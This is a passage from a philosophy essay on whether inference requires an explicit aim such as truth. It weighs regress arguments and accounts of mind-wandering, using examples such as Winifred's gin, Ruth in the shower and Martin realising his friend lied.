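It doesn't help either to replace the background belief with something weaker, such as an impression or a degree of confidence. She would still have to form the impression without an aim. If she had instead been one-seventh confident all along that the stores were closed, since they close one day in seven, she would also have been six-sevenths confident that she could buy gin, which would have favoured the opposite conclusion.

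Vermaire's regress depends on the aim of reasoning being truth, whereas the regress that McHugh and Way tried to avoid would arise whatever the aim was. If a billionaire offered you money to believe in an afterlife, you could see that the belief would make you rich before you held it, but you couldn't see that it would be true without already believing in one.

The argument is limited because the explicit-end thesis doesn't say that the goal has to be truth. Vermaire therefore extends it to two other candidates. Aiming at knowledge fails for the same reason, because Winifred can't tell which belief would be knowledge until she has drawn her conclusion. Aiming to believe what the evidence supports also fails, because she has to form a view about what it supports. Perhaps she only wants to settle the question. She can see in advance that concluding "I can't buy gin" would settle it, but so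 would concluding "I can buy gin". Even if her wish to settle the question explains why she thought about it, it can't explain why she drew one conclusion rather than the other.

Another possible reply is that Winifred aims to let the evidence decide, whatever it favours. Vermaire discusses the philosopher Ernest Sosa's version of this idea, on which people can aim at the truth by not interfering with how they form beliefs. Vermaire answers that this falls well short of aiming at the truth in forming a particular belief. He seems to be right. A juror who dislikes the defendant may try hard to put her dislike aside for the sake of the truth, but her effort to be fair doesn't settle what she should conclude.

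### Aims of the thinker and aims of the process

The regress depends on the principle that aiming requires a belief about means. McHugh and Way reject this principle because they hold that a thinker aims to get things right by being disposed to correct herself. Horst also rejects it, because he thinks the power to reason can supply the aim.

Vermaire replies that a disposition isn't an aim. He is disposed to feel drowsy when he inhales chloroform, but he isn't aiming at drowsiness. He still wouldn't be aiming at it if he became more sensitive over time and his drowsiness became a more reliable sign of chloroform. He also points out that McHugh and Way, in describing how people correct themselves, write that a reasoner "sees" that a rule will lead her astray. That sounds like a belief about means, which their account was supposed to do without.

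Against Horst, he argues that the power to reason doesn't fully explain its own exercise. If you see a chipmunk and infer that there is a mammal in front of you, a full explanation of your inference has to mention the chipmunk. Intentions don't fully explain actions either, since one can still ask why Horst's traveller to Nepal intends to climb Everest. So if an aim had to explain an act fully, intentions wouldn't give people aims. If a partial explanation is enough, ordinary dispositions also meet the requirement, and Horst has no reason to prefer his special power.

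The chloroform example is a little unfair to McHugh and Way, because their dispositions detect and correct mistakes, which drowsiness doesn't do. Balance is a closer comparison. A passenger standing on a bus shifts her weight as it turns, and shifts back if she has leaned too far, usually without thinking about it. These adjustments are plainly for keeping her upright, but it would be odd to insist that she makes each one because she believes it will do that. If reasoning is like this, McHugh and Way are right that it has an aim, and Vermaire is right that the aim needn't be the thinker's.

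Vermaire allows that people's judgments may have aims that come from natural selection, or even from a higher power's design. His argument is only about the thinker's own aims. It therefore counts strongly against the explicit-end thesis, at least if the end is truth, but not against the functional-aim thesis.

Vermaire's further complaint does affect some versions of the functional-aim thesis. Philosophers wanted a truth-aim to explain why people can't believe things at will, why false beliefs are incorrect, and why evidence makes a belief rational. Vermaire argues that a mere tendency to form true beliefs explains none of this. The tendency often fails because people reason badly, yet they still can't decide to ignore the truth and believe whatever suits them. A tendency also doesn't create a standard that anyone ought to meet. Chloroform tends to put people to sleep, but someone who stayed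 awake after inhaling it wouldn't be irrational. This matters for McHugh and Way, who use the aim of reasoning to explain what good reasoning is. Someone who accepts a functional aim but explains good reasoning in some other way can ignore the complaint.

### Judgments that rest directly on evidence

McGrath, in *A Limitation on the Agency Involved in Judgment*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose you are visiting St. Louis and want to go to the best café in town. Your friend Eve tells you that it is Blueprint, so you go there. Her remark explains why you go, but only because it convinces you that Blueprint is the best, or probably the best. If you had thought she was joking, you wouldn't have gone because of it. McGrath concludes that whenever people act for an aim on the basis of evidence, they do so because the evidence leads them to believe that the act will,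 or probably will, achieve the aim.

Assertion works this way. Someone who wants to tell the truth may assert that a law has passed because she read it in a newspaper, but only because reading it convinced her that the law had passed. A liar's evidence also has to convince him of something first, in his case that what he is about to assert is false.

McGrath argues that we don't judge in order to affirm the truth. Suppose you learn that a candidate is far ahead in the polls, and you judge that she will win. Your judgment seems to rest directly on what you know about the polls. If you were judging in order to affirm the truth, you would first have to believe that she will win, or that she probably will, and then judge on the basis of that belief. But people normally come to believe things by judging them, and you can't acquire the belief that she will win by basing it on itself. You could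 start from the belief that she probably will, but then you would have to leap from "probably" to "will". That step is questionable, and it is unnecessary if the polls already justify the conclusion.

A defender of the truth-aim could say that judging only expresses beliefs people already have and never produces new ones. McGrath thinks this reply gives up too much, because people who are unsure about something want to reach a judgment in order to make up their minds, not to get a sign that their minds are already made up. Vermaire's regress makes the reply even less attractive, because if the belief came before the judgment, we still have to explain how the thinker formed it.

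People may also sometimes seem to act for an aim directly on evidence, as when a driver sees an obstacle and brakes at once, apparently without first forming a belief about how to avoid it. McGrath doubts that this is a counterexample, and in any case he restricts his argument to evidence that consists of beliefs, which is enough to cover Winifred and Ruth. Like Vermaire, he leaves aside the idea that a judgment could have an aim of its own, apart from the thinker's. He regards this as a metaphor that still needs explaining.

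### Aimless steps in aimed activities

Vermaire insists that people often inquire for the sake of the truth. A reporter meets an inside source because she wants to know how much the governor knew about corruption. A student cross-multiplies because he thinks it is a good way to find x. Both can see that what they are doing is a means to the truth before they know what the truth is. But the student can't draw his conclusion in this way, because to see that "x is 5" is the right thing to believe is already to see that x is 5.

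A child may take years to stop believing in Santa Claus, collecting evidence and wrestling with doubts, but on Vermaire's account only the final change of mind can be an inference. That change has no smaller steps that the child could take more slowly. Falling asleep is similar. People draw the curtains, lie down and close their eyes in order to sleep, but they don't then fall asleep by doing something else.

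This explains why it seems so obvious that reasoning has a goal. In most of the examples philosophers use, somebody is trying to answer a question, and it is easy to attribute the goal of the whole activity to each step. Hopkins's definition of reasoning as goal-directed describes the activity fairly accurately, but if Vermaire is right, it is wrong about the individual steps.

A defender of explicit ends could instead claim that an inference counts as reasoning only when it belongs to an inquiry that has a goal. Vermaire's argument doesn't rule this out, because Winifred was inquiring. He also says it is hard to imagine an isolated inference, made while the thinker isn't attending to any question. Ruth's realisation in the shower seems to be just such an inference. The claim would therefore exclude it, but only by stipulation, unless there is some reason to think that the surrounding inquiry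 is what makes an inference reasoning. Her inference has the same premises and conclusion in the shower as at the kitchen table, and she would defend it in the same way.

### Inferring without knowing why

Other philosophers argue that people can infer without being aware of what they are doing. In *Inference without Reckoning*, Siegel describes someone who normally eats three slices of pepperoni pizza but tonight stops after one and concludes that the pizza is yucky. He is responding to four things without knowing it: the pepperoni tastes very salty, it looks greasy, it reminds him of an enemy who loves pepperoni, and he has recently felt the force of moral arguments against eating meat. If these things changed, he would become less confident that the pizza was yucky.

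Siegel counts this as an inference because the quality of his conclusion depends on the quality of his grounds. An enemy's taste for pepperoni is a poor reason to avoid it, and the moral arguments may be a better one. She uses the case to argue against the view that people who infer must be able to tell, on reflection, why they are drawing their conclusion.

The pizza eater doesn't know what he is responding to, but he could in principle still be pursuing a goal by responding to it. Vermaire allows that a belief about means may be hidden from introspection, and an aim could be hidden in the same way. If the case really is one of inference, it shows only that inference doesn't require a conscious aim.

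Not everyone would agree that it is. In another of Siegel's examples, someone in line at the post office suddenly thinks that the clerk is kind, without knowing which features of her manner prompted the thought. In *What Reasoning Might Be*, Valaris (2017) denies that quick readings of other people's emotions are inferences. He argues that misreading a face is more like a perceptual illusion than like bad reasoning, and that nobody would accuse you of haste for it. This disagreement doesn't affect Ruth's case, because she knows why she thinks the shop is shut.

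Siegel's comparisons between inference and other mental transitions are more useful for the question about goals. Someone who notices that the sky is getting dark may remember that she needs light bulbs, merely because she associates darkness with light. Someone who thinks sixteen people fit in the room may next think there are sixteen days until the full moon, because the sentences have a similar rhythm. And someone who has searched three rooms for a passport may suddenly believe that it isn't in the house, though her belief isn't a response to the search. None of these thinkers draws the second thought from the information in the first. Siegel can therefore explain why these transitions aren't inferences without asking whether the thinker had a goal.

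Siegel applies the same approach to a wandering mind. Boghossian's example of a transition that isn't inference was a depressed man who thinks that he is having fun and is then reminded of how much suffering there is in the world. Siegel replies that Boghossian hasn't described the case fully enough to rule out inference. If the man is thinking that his fun is an anomaly, he may well be inferring that most people are suffering. Whether he is inferring depends on how one thought leads to the next, and a drifting train of thought could contain both inferences and associations.

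This gives the no-aim thesis an incomplete way to distinguish reasoning from drifting. Siegel calls inference a distinctive kind of response to information, and she doubts that anyone can explain responding to evidence in terms of other psychological notions. McHugh and Way want an explanation of what it is to base one belief on another, and she doesn't provide one. A defender of the no-aim thesis may have to accept that people can recognise basing and contrast it with other things but can't define it.

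### Settling a question

In *Who is a Reasoner?*, Levy also drops the requirement that reasoning be conscious and explicit, but he still requires it to have an aim. One of his examples is an experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király in which 14-month-old infants watched an adult turn on a light panel with her head. The infants later used their own heads if her hands had been free, but not if her hands had been occupied. It is natural to describe the infants as reasoning that she would have used her hands if that had worked, so using the head must be necessary. They probably lack some of the concepts needed to go through these steps consciously and explicitly. Levy argues that they were reasoning anyway, because their thinking was a response to what they had seen and an observer can represent it as if it were explicit.

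He makes similar use of Betty, a New Caledonian crow who bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a basket of food out of a tube. He claims only that a definition of reasoning shouldn't rule out in advance that Betty was reasoning. Betty obviously had a goal, and the infants probably wanted to turn on the light. So these examples support the view that reasoning can happen without conscious steps, but not that it can happen without a goal.

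Levy thinks the constitutive aim of reasoning is to settle questions. Someone planning a route from King's Cross to Bethnal Green isn't reasoning about it if she doesn't care that her plan only gets her to Liverpool Street. A reasoner needn't represent the question or the aim of settling it. It is enough that she would give up a pattern of thought if she learned it was fallacious, or would notice if she had too little evidence to answer.

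Levy argues that the aim of settling questions explains why some transitions aren't reasoning. Nobody reasons from "today is Wednesday" to "71 is prime", even though 71 is always prime and so the step can never lead from a truth to a falsehood. Levy says it is hard to see what question the thinker could be trying to settle, but an obvious candidate is whether 71 is prime. If a student with that question on her homework moved from the day of the week to the answer, the step would look no more like reasoning than before. The problem seems to be that the day has no apparent connection to the number. If so, the example gives no special support to the claim that reasoning aims to settle questions.

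In a note, Levy discusses a case much like Ruth's, in which it simply occurs to someone that the parent-teacher meeting will fall on her birthday, since it is scheduled for Wednesday. She seems to him more like someone who has had "a flash of insight" than like a reasoner. He admits that this is partly a matter of conflicting intuitions, and suggests that his account of aiming to settle a question is liberal enough to include some cases of this kind.

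An inquiry in the ordinary sense would bring a goal back in, because an inquirer wants an answer. Jane Friedman (2015) offers a fairly definite test for inquiry in *Why Suspend Judging?*, where she argues that anyone who is inquiring into a question is suspending judgment about it. Ruth has suspended judgment about whether the shop is open when she is at the kitchen table, but not when she is in the shower, because in that case she has never considered the matter. On this test she isn't inquiring there, and if reasoning has to settle an inquiry of this kind, she isn't reasoning either.

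If, on the other hand, a thinker can aim to settle a question merely by being ready to correct her conclusion, then Ruth probably has that aim. But then she doesn't need to have asked anything, and her aim is almost the same as the one McHugh and Way describe. Levy's account therefore supports the explicit-end thesis only on the strict reading, which he rejects when he says that the reasoner needn't represent the question.

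### Thoughts that simply arrive

Galen Strawson's view is more radical, because he holds that people do very little of their thinking themselves. In *Mental ballistics*, Strawson (2003) reports that when he considers his own mental life, thoughts seem mostly to happen to him. For example, he wants some coffee and wonders where the filter papers are. He knows he has to go to Charing Cross and finds himself thinking about the best way to travel. Seli (2017) explains in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* that Strawson counts only two kinds of mental event as actions, volition and what he calls catalysis, which is preparing one's mind to receive thoughts.

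Strawson applies this view to practical reasoning too. In a passage quoted in Wu's *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, he writes that the movement of reason to a choice may feel like action but is really a "distinctively rational reflex". Wu contrasts this with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that people have "all the leeway in the world" in how they represent what they think about. The two remarks may be compatible, because a person can choose to think about a problem in a new way and still have no choice about what then strikes her as following from it.

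If Strawson is right, nobody can argue that reasoning has an aim on the grounds that people do it on purpose. McGrath mentions Strawson's view as one of the options that remain once we give up the idea that judging is an act with an aim. The view also fits Vermaire's distinction fairly well. Catalysis is roughly what Winifred does when she asks herself about the gin and tries to remember the opening hours, and her conclusion then comes to her.

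But a thought can arrive without effort and still serve a goal. In Strawson's own examples, he wonders about the filter papers when he wants coffee and about the route when he has somewhere to go. He didn't decide to have these thoughts, but his goals help explain why he had them then. Reflexes also have functions. Blinking protects the eyes from flying objects, whether or not people intend it to. So if all inference were reflex, this would count against the idea that people infer as a means to an end, but inference could still have a function.

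### Standards without an aim

People who deny that reasoning needs an aim still have to explain what reasoning is and what makes it good or bad. Valaris explains it in terms of possibilities. On his view, to believe something is to rule out the possibilities in which it is false. In one of his examples, Alma is playing poker with Beth and holds the ace of hearts, but hasn't yet considered whether Beth has four aces. When she does, she sees that Beth can't have four aces if Alma has one of them. Alma has already ruled out the possibilities in which she lacks the ace of hearts, so seeing this is the same thing as coming to believe that Beth doesn't have four aces.

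On this account, reasoning just is accepting a conclusion by taking the evidence to support it. Alma doesn't assess her evidence and then do something further to acquire the belief, so she needs no aim to guide her from one to the other. Valaris allows that people may choose which question to consider, but he thinks that believing something because one intends to would be wishful thinking. Ruth's case fits the account easily, since she sees that the shop can't be open, given the holiday. Her beliefs about the holiday also supply a standard, because they commit her to this conclusion whether or not she draws it.

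Valaris bases his account on the idea that the epistemic aim of reasoning is to reduce uncertainty about the world. But his explanation of inference depends little on this aim. Someone could accept that inferring reduces uncertainty by ruling out possibilities without accepting that reducing uncertainty is the purpose of inferring.

Another proposal concerns how we evaluate thinking. Chrisman and Hubbs (2025), in *Epistemic normativity as autotelic*, call an evaluation heterotelic if it judges what someone does by how well it brings about some further result. We judge a baker's work by whether it produces the loaf she wanted, and we can judge a chess move by whether it helps bring about checkmate, even if the player had something else in mind. So evaluation by a constitutive aim is heterotelic too, whether or not the thinker represents the aim. Chrisman and Hubbs think that the evaluation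 of judgment and suspension of judgment is instead autotelic, meaning that the standard comes from a conception of the activity itself and not from something it might produce. If they are right, McHugh and Way are mistaken to compare reasoning with building a house. But "autotelic" means having an end in itself, which is not quite the same as having no end, so the proposal doesn't clearly support the no-aim thesis.

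Hofmann, in *The norm of reasoning*, proposes that a constitutive norm distinguishes reasoning from other mental transitions. Reasoning is correct if the thinker properly responds to a sufficient reason for her conclusion, meaning a fact that actually favours it. Incorrect reasoning is still reasoning, just as a false belief is still a belief. Hofmann often writes that reasoning "aims" at following good reasons, but he explains that he means only that the norm applies, not that the thinker has an intention. Ruth is therefore subject to the norm in the shower even though she isn't trying to meet any standard.

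This norm is stricter than most. McHugh and Way say that the man in Williams's example, who mistakes petrol for gin, reasons well when he forms the intention to take a sip. On Hofmann's account he reasons incorrectly, because there is no good reason to drink what is in the glass. He may still be exercising an ability that usually leads him to respond to good reasons.

Hofmann's main evidence is that people can reason to exactly the attitudes they can hold for reasons. They can reason to beliefs and intentions, and perhaps to fear of a dangerous dog, but nobody can reason to a pain. The match is less impressive than it looks, because he excludes cases that would not fit. For example, he calls the visual system's inference of an object's shape from a flat image "inferential processing" and not reasoning because, he says, people don't see things for reasons. He insists that it is still a substantive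 claim that this norm governs the remaining cases. That seems fair, but someone who thinks an aim governs them could explain the same match.

Hofmann also leaves open where the norm comes from. His best guess, offered in a note, is that the capacity to reason has the biological function of producing beliefs and intentions that people hold for good reasons. If so, Ruth would need no goal to reason, but the standard for her reasoning would depend on that function.

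## What makes thought undirected

Martin is walking home when a car goes past playing a song he knows. It reminds him of his friend Clare, who loves the band. She had told him she missed the band's concert in the spring because she was at home with flu. Then he remembers that last week she complained about how hot the hall had been that night. He realises that she was there and must have lied to him.

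Martin hadn't been wondering about Clare, but if asked why he thinks she lied, he would repeat the two things she said, so his last step looks like an inference. If his thought was also undirected, he is a counterexample to the explicit-end thesis, as Ruth seemed to be in the shower. But if a psychologist stopped Martin and asked whether his mind had been wandering, he would probably say yes, and it wouldn't be clear what he meant. He might mean only that he wasn't thinking about his walk, or that nothing was keeping his thoughts on one topic. Neither means that he had no goal, so we can't use an experiment on mind wandering to test the thesis until we know what the participants were reporting.

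### Thoughts unrelated to a task

Psychologists usually define mind-wandering as task-unrelated thought, and often add that the thought must not be about anything the person is perceiving. Murray and Krasich's *Can the Mind Wander Intentionally?* cites a survey finding that over 90 percent of the papers on mind-wandering published in 2016 assumed the task-unrelated definition. This definition is easy to use in a laboratory. In the kind of experiment described in Irving and Glasser's *Mind-Wandering* (2020), participants press a key to match the direction of an arrow, and about once a minute they answer an on-screen question about what they were just thinking.

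Irving and Glasser object that the standard definition of mind-wandering as task-unrelated thought covers too many kinds of thought. During a lecture, a student's thoughts may drift from groceries to a joke to a camping trip, or she may solve her calculus homework in her head or obsess about a fight with a friend. All of these count as mind-wandering under the definition because they are unrelated to the lecture, yet solving the calculus problems is clearly goal-directed reasoning. A researcher who found that people reason during task-unrelated thought might therefore have found only goal-directed reasoning about something other than the task.

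A person's task is also unclear outside the laboratory. Researchers studying daily life ask people whether they are thinking about something other than what they are doing. Irving and Thompson, in *The Philosophy of Mind-Wandering*, imagine a programmer on the train home whose mind drifts to some code. She could say that she is now working on the code, in which case her thoughts are related to her task.

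Martin's thoughts are unrelated to walking, but they would be just as unrelated if he had been trying to work out whether Clare had lied, so we can't tell from the definition whether he had a goal.

### Guided and unguided attention

The calculus and the fight hold the student's attention, while groceries and camping don't. Irving (2016) uses this difference to define mind-wandering in *Mind-wandering is unguided attention*. A person's attention is guided when she would feel pulled back to her current focus if something distracted her from it. Her mind is wandering when her attention is unguided.

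Irving takes the idea of guidance from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that we guide our behaviour when we would adjust it to make up for interference. In Irving and Thompson's example, someone you are talking to moves too close and you feel drawn to step back. You were guiding your distance even before they moved, because you would have corrected it if it had become too small. In the same way, a mathematician working on a proof in a library guides her attention even if nobody disturbs her.

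Guided attention involves two kinds of control, which Irving and Glasser call proactive and regulatory. Proactive control makes a person more likely to attend to what is relevant to her goal, and regulatory control brings her back when she strays. For example, a student following a lecture may glance at somebody texting beside her, feel briefly frustrated and return to the lecture. By contrast, when someone's thoughts drift from groceries to camping, nothing brings them back to groceries.

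But thought can be guided without having a goal, so lacking a goal doesn't necessarily make it undirected. Irving and Thompson predict that people who are ruminating would also feel pulled back if something distracted them, because their distress keeps returning them to the same topic, even though they may not want to think about it at all. Rumination may also be a problem for the explicit-end thesis, if people draw conclusions while they brood. Martin might lie awake that night, unable to stop thinking about Clare, and infer that she had probably lied about her birthday as well. But some rumination has a goal, as in Irving's example of a teacher who obsessively considers how to improve after a poor evaluation.

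The two definitions also cover different thoughts in practice. Irving and Glasser report a study in which Mills, Irving and colleagues trained people to classify their thoughts whenever a phone app interrupted them. Whether a thought was unguided was independent of whether it was task-unrelated, so counts of task-unrelated thought are a poor substitute for counts of unguided thought.

If a cyclist's bell distracted Martin just after the song reminded him of Clare, he would probably go on to think about bicycles or dinner without feeling that he had left anything unfinished. By Irving's test, his attention was therefore unguided at that point. Once he thinks that she lied, the thought may hold his attention, and a bell will no longer get rid of it. The test is harder to apply in between, when he has remembered the remark about the hot hall but hasn't yet seen what follows from it. Guidance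 may have begun before the inference if he already feels that something doesn't make sense, but the inference came first if the conclusion simply occurs to him.

Irving's definition doesn't rule out the second possibility, because it concerns what would keep a train of thought on its topic, not how one thought supports another. Irving also holds that the same sequence of mental states can unfold with or without a goal directing it. If Martin would be inferring by going through his sequence on purpose, it is hard to see why he wouldn't be by drifting through it, as long as his belief rests on the same two remarks.

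### The puzzle of the purposeful wanderer

Irving developed his definition partly to explain how mind-wandering can seem purposeless when wandering thoughts often turn to the thinker's goals. It seems purposeless because we contrast it with activities like planning a trip. Yet the psychologist Eric Klinger's work on current concerns suggests that people's minds often wander to their goals. In an experiment that Irving and Thompson describe, Morsella and colleagues told some participants that they would have to answer questions about the names of the American states after a concentration task. About 70 percent of these participants' wandering thoughts were about geography, compared with less than 10 percent in the control conditions.

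Irving's solution, in *Drifting and Directed Minds* (2021), is to treat motivation and guidance as two separate causes of mental action. A goal motivates a thought if it causes the person to have it. Motivation and guidance usually occur together, but when the mind wanders, goals can motivate thoughts without guiding them. The coming quiz may cause Nebraska to cross a participant's mind, but if her thoughts then move on to her grandmother's house in Omaha and from there to apple pie, she won't feel pulled back to the states. Her wandering is purposeful in that her goals cause some of it, but purposeless in that it is unguided. Irving adds that "purposeless" doesn't mean that wandering has no function.

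This distinction helps answer a defender of explicit ends who says that Ruth's standing plan to buy paint was directing her thinking in the shower. The plan might explain why the shop crossed her mind. But the explicit-end thesis requires her to draw the conclusion for the sake of the goal, and a goal can cause her to draw it without her doing so for its sake. Wanting to do well in an interview can make a candidate sweat, but she doesn't sweat in order to do well. If the defender counts any causal influence from a goal as enough, the thesis becomes much easier to satisfy, but it is no longer a claim that reasoning is directed.

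### Attention we could control but don't

Levy (2024), in *Attention and Voluntariness in the Wandering Mind*, agrees that mind-wandering is passive but offers two counterexamples to Irving's definition. In the first, you watch a mildly interesting television show while running on a treadmill in an empty gym. Almost anything else would draw your attention away, and you wouldn't feel pulled back, but nothing else happens, so you watch to the end. Your attention is unguided, yet your mind hasn't wandered. In the second, you are reading a novel whose descriptions of food remind you of a meal on holiday. You imagine giving a dinner party and then becoming a celebrity chef. You keep feeling pulled back to the novel but can't resist the daydream. Your mind wanders, although your attention seems to be guided.

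The treadmill case is a problem for Irving. He could appeal to the mechanism that produces the pull under normal conditions, but Levy replies that an empty gym is not abnormal. The case of the novel is less convincing. You would feel pulled back to the novel, but if something distracted you from daydreaming about being a celebrity chef, you wouldn't feel pulled back to the daydream. Irving's 2016 wording concerns your current focus, which is the daydream, so it gives the right result. Levy relies on a later wording, under which attention is unguided only if there is nothing you would feel uncomfortable neglecting. Martin may likewise feel that he ought to be rehearsing a wedding speech, but that goal isn't guiding his thoughts about Clare.

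Levy proposes instead that mind-wandering is voluntarily passive attention. "Voluntary" here means that the person has the power to prevent what is happening and doesn't use it. A patient undergoes an operation voluntarily in this sense, though the surgeon performs it. When our minds wander, we could direct our attention but let other things direct it. A ruminator has lost this power. Levy's evidence includes a card-sorting study in which ruminators tended to keep following a rule after feedback had shown that it no longer worked. This is rather indirect evidence that they can't stop brooding, and Levy allows that they may retain a general ability to stop that their present condition keeps them from using.

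On Levy's account, Martin's thought was undirected if he could have turned his mind to dinner and just didn't, but that is a power over his attention. Once he had remembered both remarks and seen how they fitted together, he couldn't have decided to believe that Clare was at home with flu, and the same would be true in a deliberate investigation. The Brains Blog's *Mental actions* takes a similar view of decisions in laboratory experiments. When a participant chooses which key to press, the decision occurs when one of several competing neural signals crosses a threshold. The post calls this crossing "paradigmatically passive" even though the signals represent the person's reasons. If reaching a conclusion is passive in the same way, Martin's passivity doesn't show that he wasn't inferring.

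### Vigilance and wandering on purpose

In *Vigilance and mind wandering*, Samuel Murray defends the standard definition. He argues that the mind wanders when a person is not being vigilant, where vigilance is the capacity to keep track of one's plans and act on them at the right time. On his account, a thought is unrelated to a task if it stops the thinker from monitoring for something she needs to notice to do the task reliably. For example, the mind of a graduate student baking a cake for a dinner party is wandering if he is thinking about a film and would therefore miss the signs that the dough is ready.

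This helps with some of the objections. After the party the student sits on the porch watching the sunset, and his mind seems to wander although he has no task. Murray replies that the student still has standing policies, such as helping his fiancée when she asks, and that he is less likely to notice her asking while his mind wanders. Murray accepts that rumination is mind-wandering, because it interferes with tasks as much as drifting does. Anyone who denies this because rumination stays on one topic is already assuming that wandering depends on how thoughts move.

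Murray has a different solution to the puzzle of the purposeful wanderer. The longer someone keeps at one task, the more she loses by neglecting her other goals, and eventually she is likely to become less focused and drift among several of them. For example, someone walking across campus to her office doesn't need to think about each step, so her mind can usefully turn to a colleague's difficult objection. Her wandering has no point at which it would be finished, but it gives her time to think about things that need it.

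By this definition, Martin's mind is wandering if thinking about Clare makes him likely to walk past the shop where he meant to buy milk. Whether he is inferring or associating makes no difference. Whether he has a goal may not matter either, since Murray allows that switching from the present task to a future one can count as mind-wandering. The definition therefore doesn't identify undirected thought, though Murray may have rescued the standard definition for the study of lapses in attention.

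People also say that they let their minds wander on purpose. Levy notes that they describe up to 40 percent of the episodes they report in the laboratory as intentional. Murray and Krasich argue that this is incompatible with the standard definition. In simplified form, their argument is:

1. Someone's mind is wandering only if she has a thought unrelated to her task.
2. If she intends to do something now, doing it becomes her task.
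3. So if she intends to let her mind wander now, wandering becomes her task.
4. A thought that contributes to performing a task is related to it.
5. The thoughts she has while wandering contribute to wandering.
6. So those thoughts are related to her task, and her mind isn't wandering.

Murray and Krasich also argue that she couldn't wander intentionally as a means to something else or as an expected side effect of it. They conclude that psychologists must give up either the standard definition or the idea of intentional mind-wandering, but they don't say which. Those who give up intentional mind-wandering can redescribe the reports of it. A gardener who chooses to think about her holiday while trimming a hedge may be having a focused daydream, and a driver on a straight road in Idaho who starts planning a talk may have switched tasks.

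The argument seems to assume that the new task replaces the old one. But a student who lets her mind wander to camping during a lecture may still have the task of listening, and her thoughts are unrelated to that task. Irving avoids the problem because, on his account, wandering doesn't depend on tasks. A person can decide to let her thoughts drift without deciding where they go. Murray and Krasich add that people still can't start wandering on command, though they may be able to keep it going once it has started. Levy suggests that some people who report intending to wander have only allowed it.

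Philosophy Talk's *The Power of Thought* points out that someone might let her thoughts wander to rest her mind. Suppose Martin went for his walk for that reason. Letting his thoughts drift then served an explicit goal. But concluding that Clare had lied did nothing to rest his mind and probably ruined the walk. So even when a person lets her mind wander for a purpose, the inferences she makes along the way needn't serve it.

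### Losing control of one's thoughts

Thomas Metzinger's account is the least favourable to the idea that Martin was mind-wandering and inferring at the same time. *Why is Mind Wandering Interesting for Philosophers?* (Metzinger, 2017) describes mind-wandering as a loss of mental autonomy, the ability to control one's own mental functions. The most important part of this autonomy is veto control, the ability to stop something already under way. Irving and Thompson illustrate veto control with someone who is about to post a letter and tightens her grip to check for a stamp. Metzinger thinks that people whose minds are wandering can't stop their thoughts in this way because they are temporarily unaware that they have the ability.

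Irving and Thompson reply that people often know that their minds are wandering. In a study by Smallwood and colleagues, readers reported "tuning out", or drifting while aware of it, at least as often as "zoning out", or drifting without noticing. Levy adds that people can stop mind-wandering without recognising it as mind-wandering. A reader who starts thinking about getting coffee can return to the page without ever thinking "my mind is wandering". Metzinger accepts that people sometimes start an episode deliberately but holds that it becomes involuntary as it unfolds. He also suspects that people overestimate their control over their thoughts. Even so, it seems unlikely that all the reports of tuning out are mistaken, since Irving and Thompson cite evidence that tuning out and zoning out differ in their effects on reading and in brain activity.

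Metzinger counts consciously drawing a logical conclusion as a mental action, which has a goal and which the thinker could stop. He thinks wandering thought goes on in a person without her doing it, like "respiration or heartbeat". If Metzinger is right, Martin may have regained control just in time to draw his conclusion, in which case his mind was no longer wandering. If he didn't, the conclusion merely happened in him, and McHugh and Way would not call it an inference, because they require an inference to be something the person does.

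Realising that a friend has lied might well jolt Martin out of his reverie, but the conclusion would cause the jolt, so the jolt can't explain how he was already in control when he drew the conclusion. Metzinger also assumes, rather than argues, that drawing a conclusion is a goal-directed action, which Vermaire denies. Without that assumption, Martin's step could be what Metzinger calls an unintentional mental behaviour, which is purposeful and often intelligent even though the person has no conscious representation of the goal. This would fit the functional-aim thesis and count against the explicit-end thesis.

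### Many small goals

Defenders of explicit ends may prefer the view of Peter Carruthers and Fabian Dorsch, which Irving and Thompson discuss. Carruthers holds that all thinking is active and goal-directed, and he compares mind-wandering to wandering around a garden. Someone strolling there may stop to smell a rose and then go to look at the pond. She does each thing on purpose, but no overall purpose connects them. On this view, a wandering mind has a series of small aims, and it wanders because they don't serve a larger one.

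Irving and Thompson object that the definition covers too much. A man might write a lecture for ten minutes, answer emails for six and then study the pigeons across the street for ninety seconds. He concentrates on each of these, but no single goal unites them, so by this definition his mind was wandering for the whole seventeen and a half minutes. Yet it wasn't wandering if we consider only the first five minutes. Experimenters need to be able to tell whether someone's mind is wandering at a given moment, and they can't do so without a principled way to choose the interval.

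If Carruthers is right, Martin's mind wandered during his walk, but the last step in his thinking was directed, because he had briefly taken up the goal of finding out whether Clare had been ill. Several minutes of thought could then be undirected and contain inferences, but each inference would be directed. The explicit-end thesis would still hold, provided that Martin really had such a goal. The story contains no sign of one. The main reason to suppose he had one is the theory that all thinking is goal-directed, so that theory can't be used as independent evidence about him.

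Dorsch's position is less clear. In a passage Irving quotes, Dorsch attributes the course of wandering thought to "the force of association" and denies that an underlying intention determines its content. If association alone produced Martin's belief that Clare lied, the belief arose in much the same way as the thought of the Roman penny in Hobbes's story, and Martin didn't infer it. But association may only have brought the two remarks to mind, one after the other, and what they implied could still be his reason for believing that she lied.

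### One definition or several

Seli, Kane and colleagues (2018), in *Mind-wandering as a natural kind*, argue that none of these definitions works by itself. The task-unrelated definition leaves out a passenger daydreaming on a bus, and defining mind-wandering as unintentional thought leaves out people who let their minds wander on purpose. They think Irving's definition leaves out some thoughts that people commonly recognise as mind-wandering, including repetitive ones. They compare mind-wandering to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of games, which resemble one another in various ways but have no one feature that they all share. Some cases are more typical than others. An intentional, guided thought unrelated to the task or the surroundings, such as the student's calculus, is like a large flat rock used as a chair. The rock has something in common with ordinary chairs, but no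 fact settles whether it is one.

By this standard Martin's thinking is a fairly typical case of mind-wandering, since it was unintentional and unrelated to his walk. That doesn't settle whether he inferred anything, because none of the features that Seli and colleagues consider concerns how one belief supports another. But his thought may have been undirected only to some degree, and testing the explicit-end thesis requires a case in which the thinker had no relevant goal, regardless of how typical the case is in other ways.

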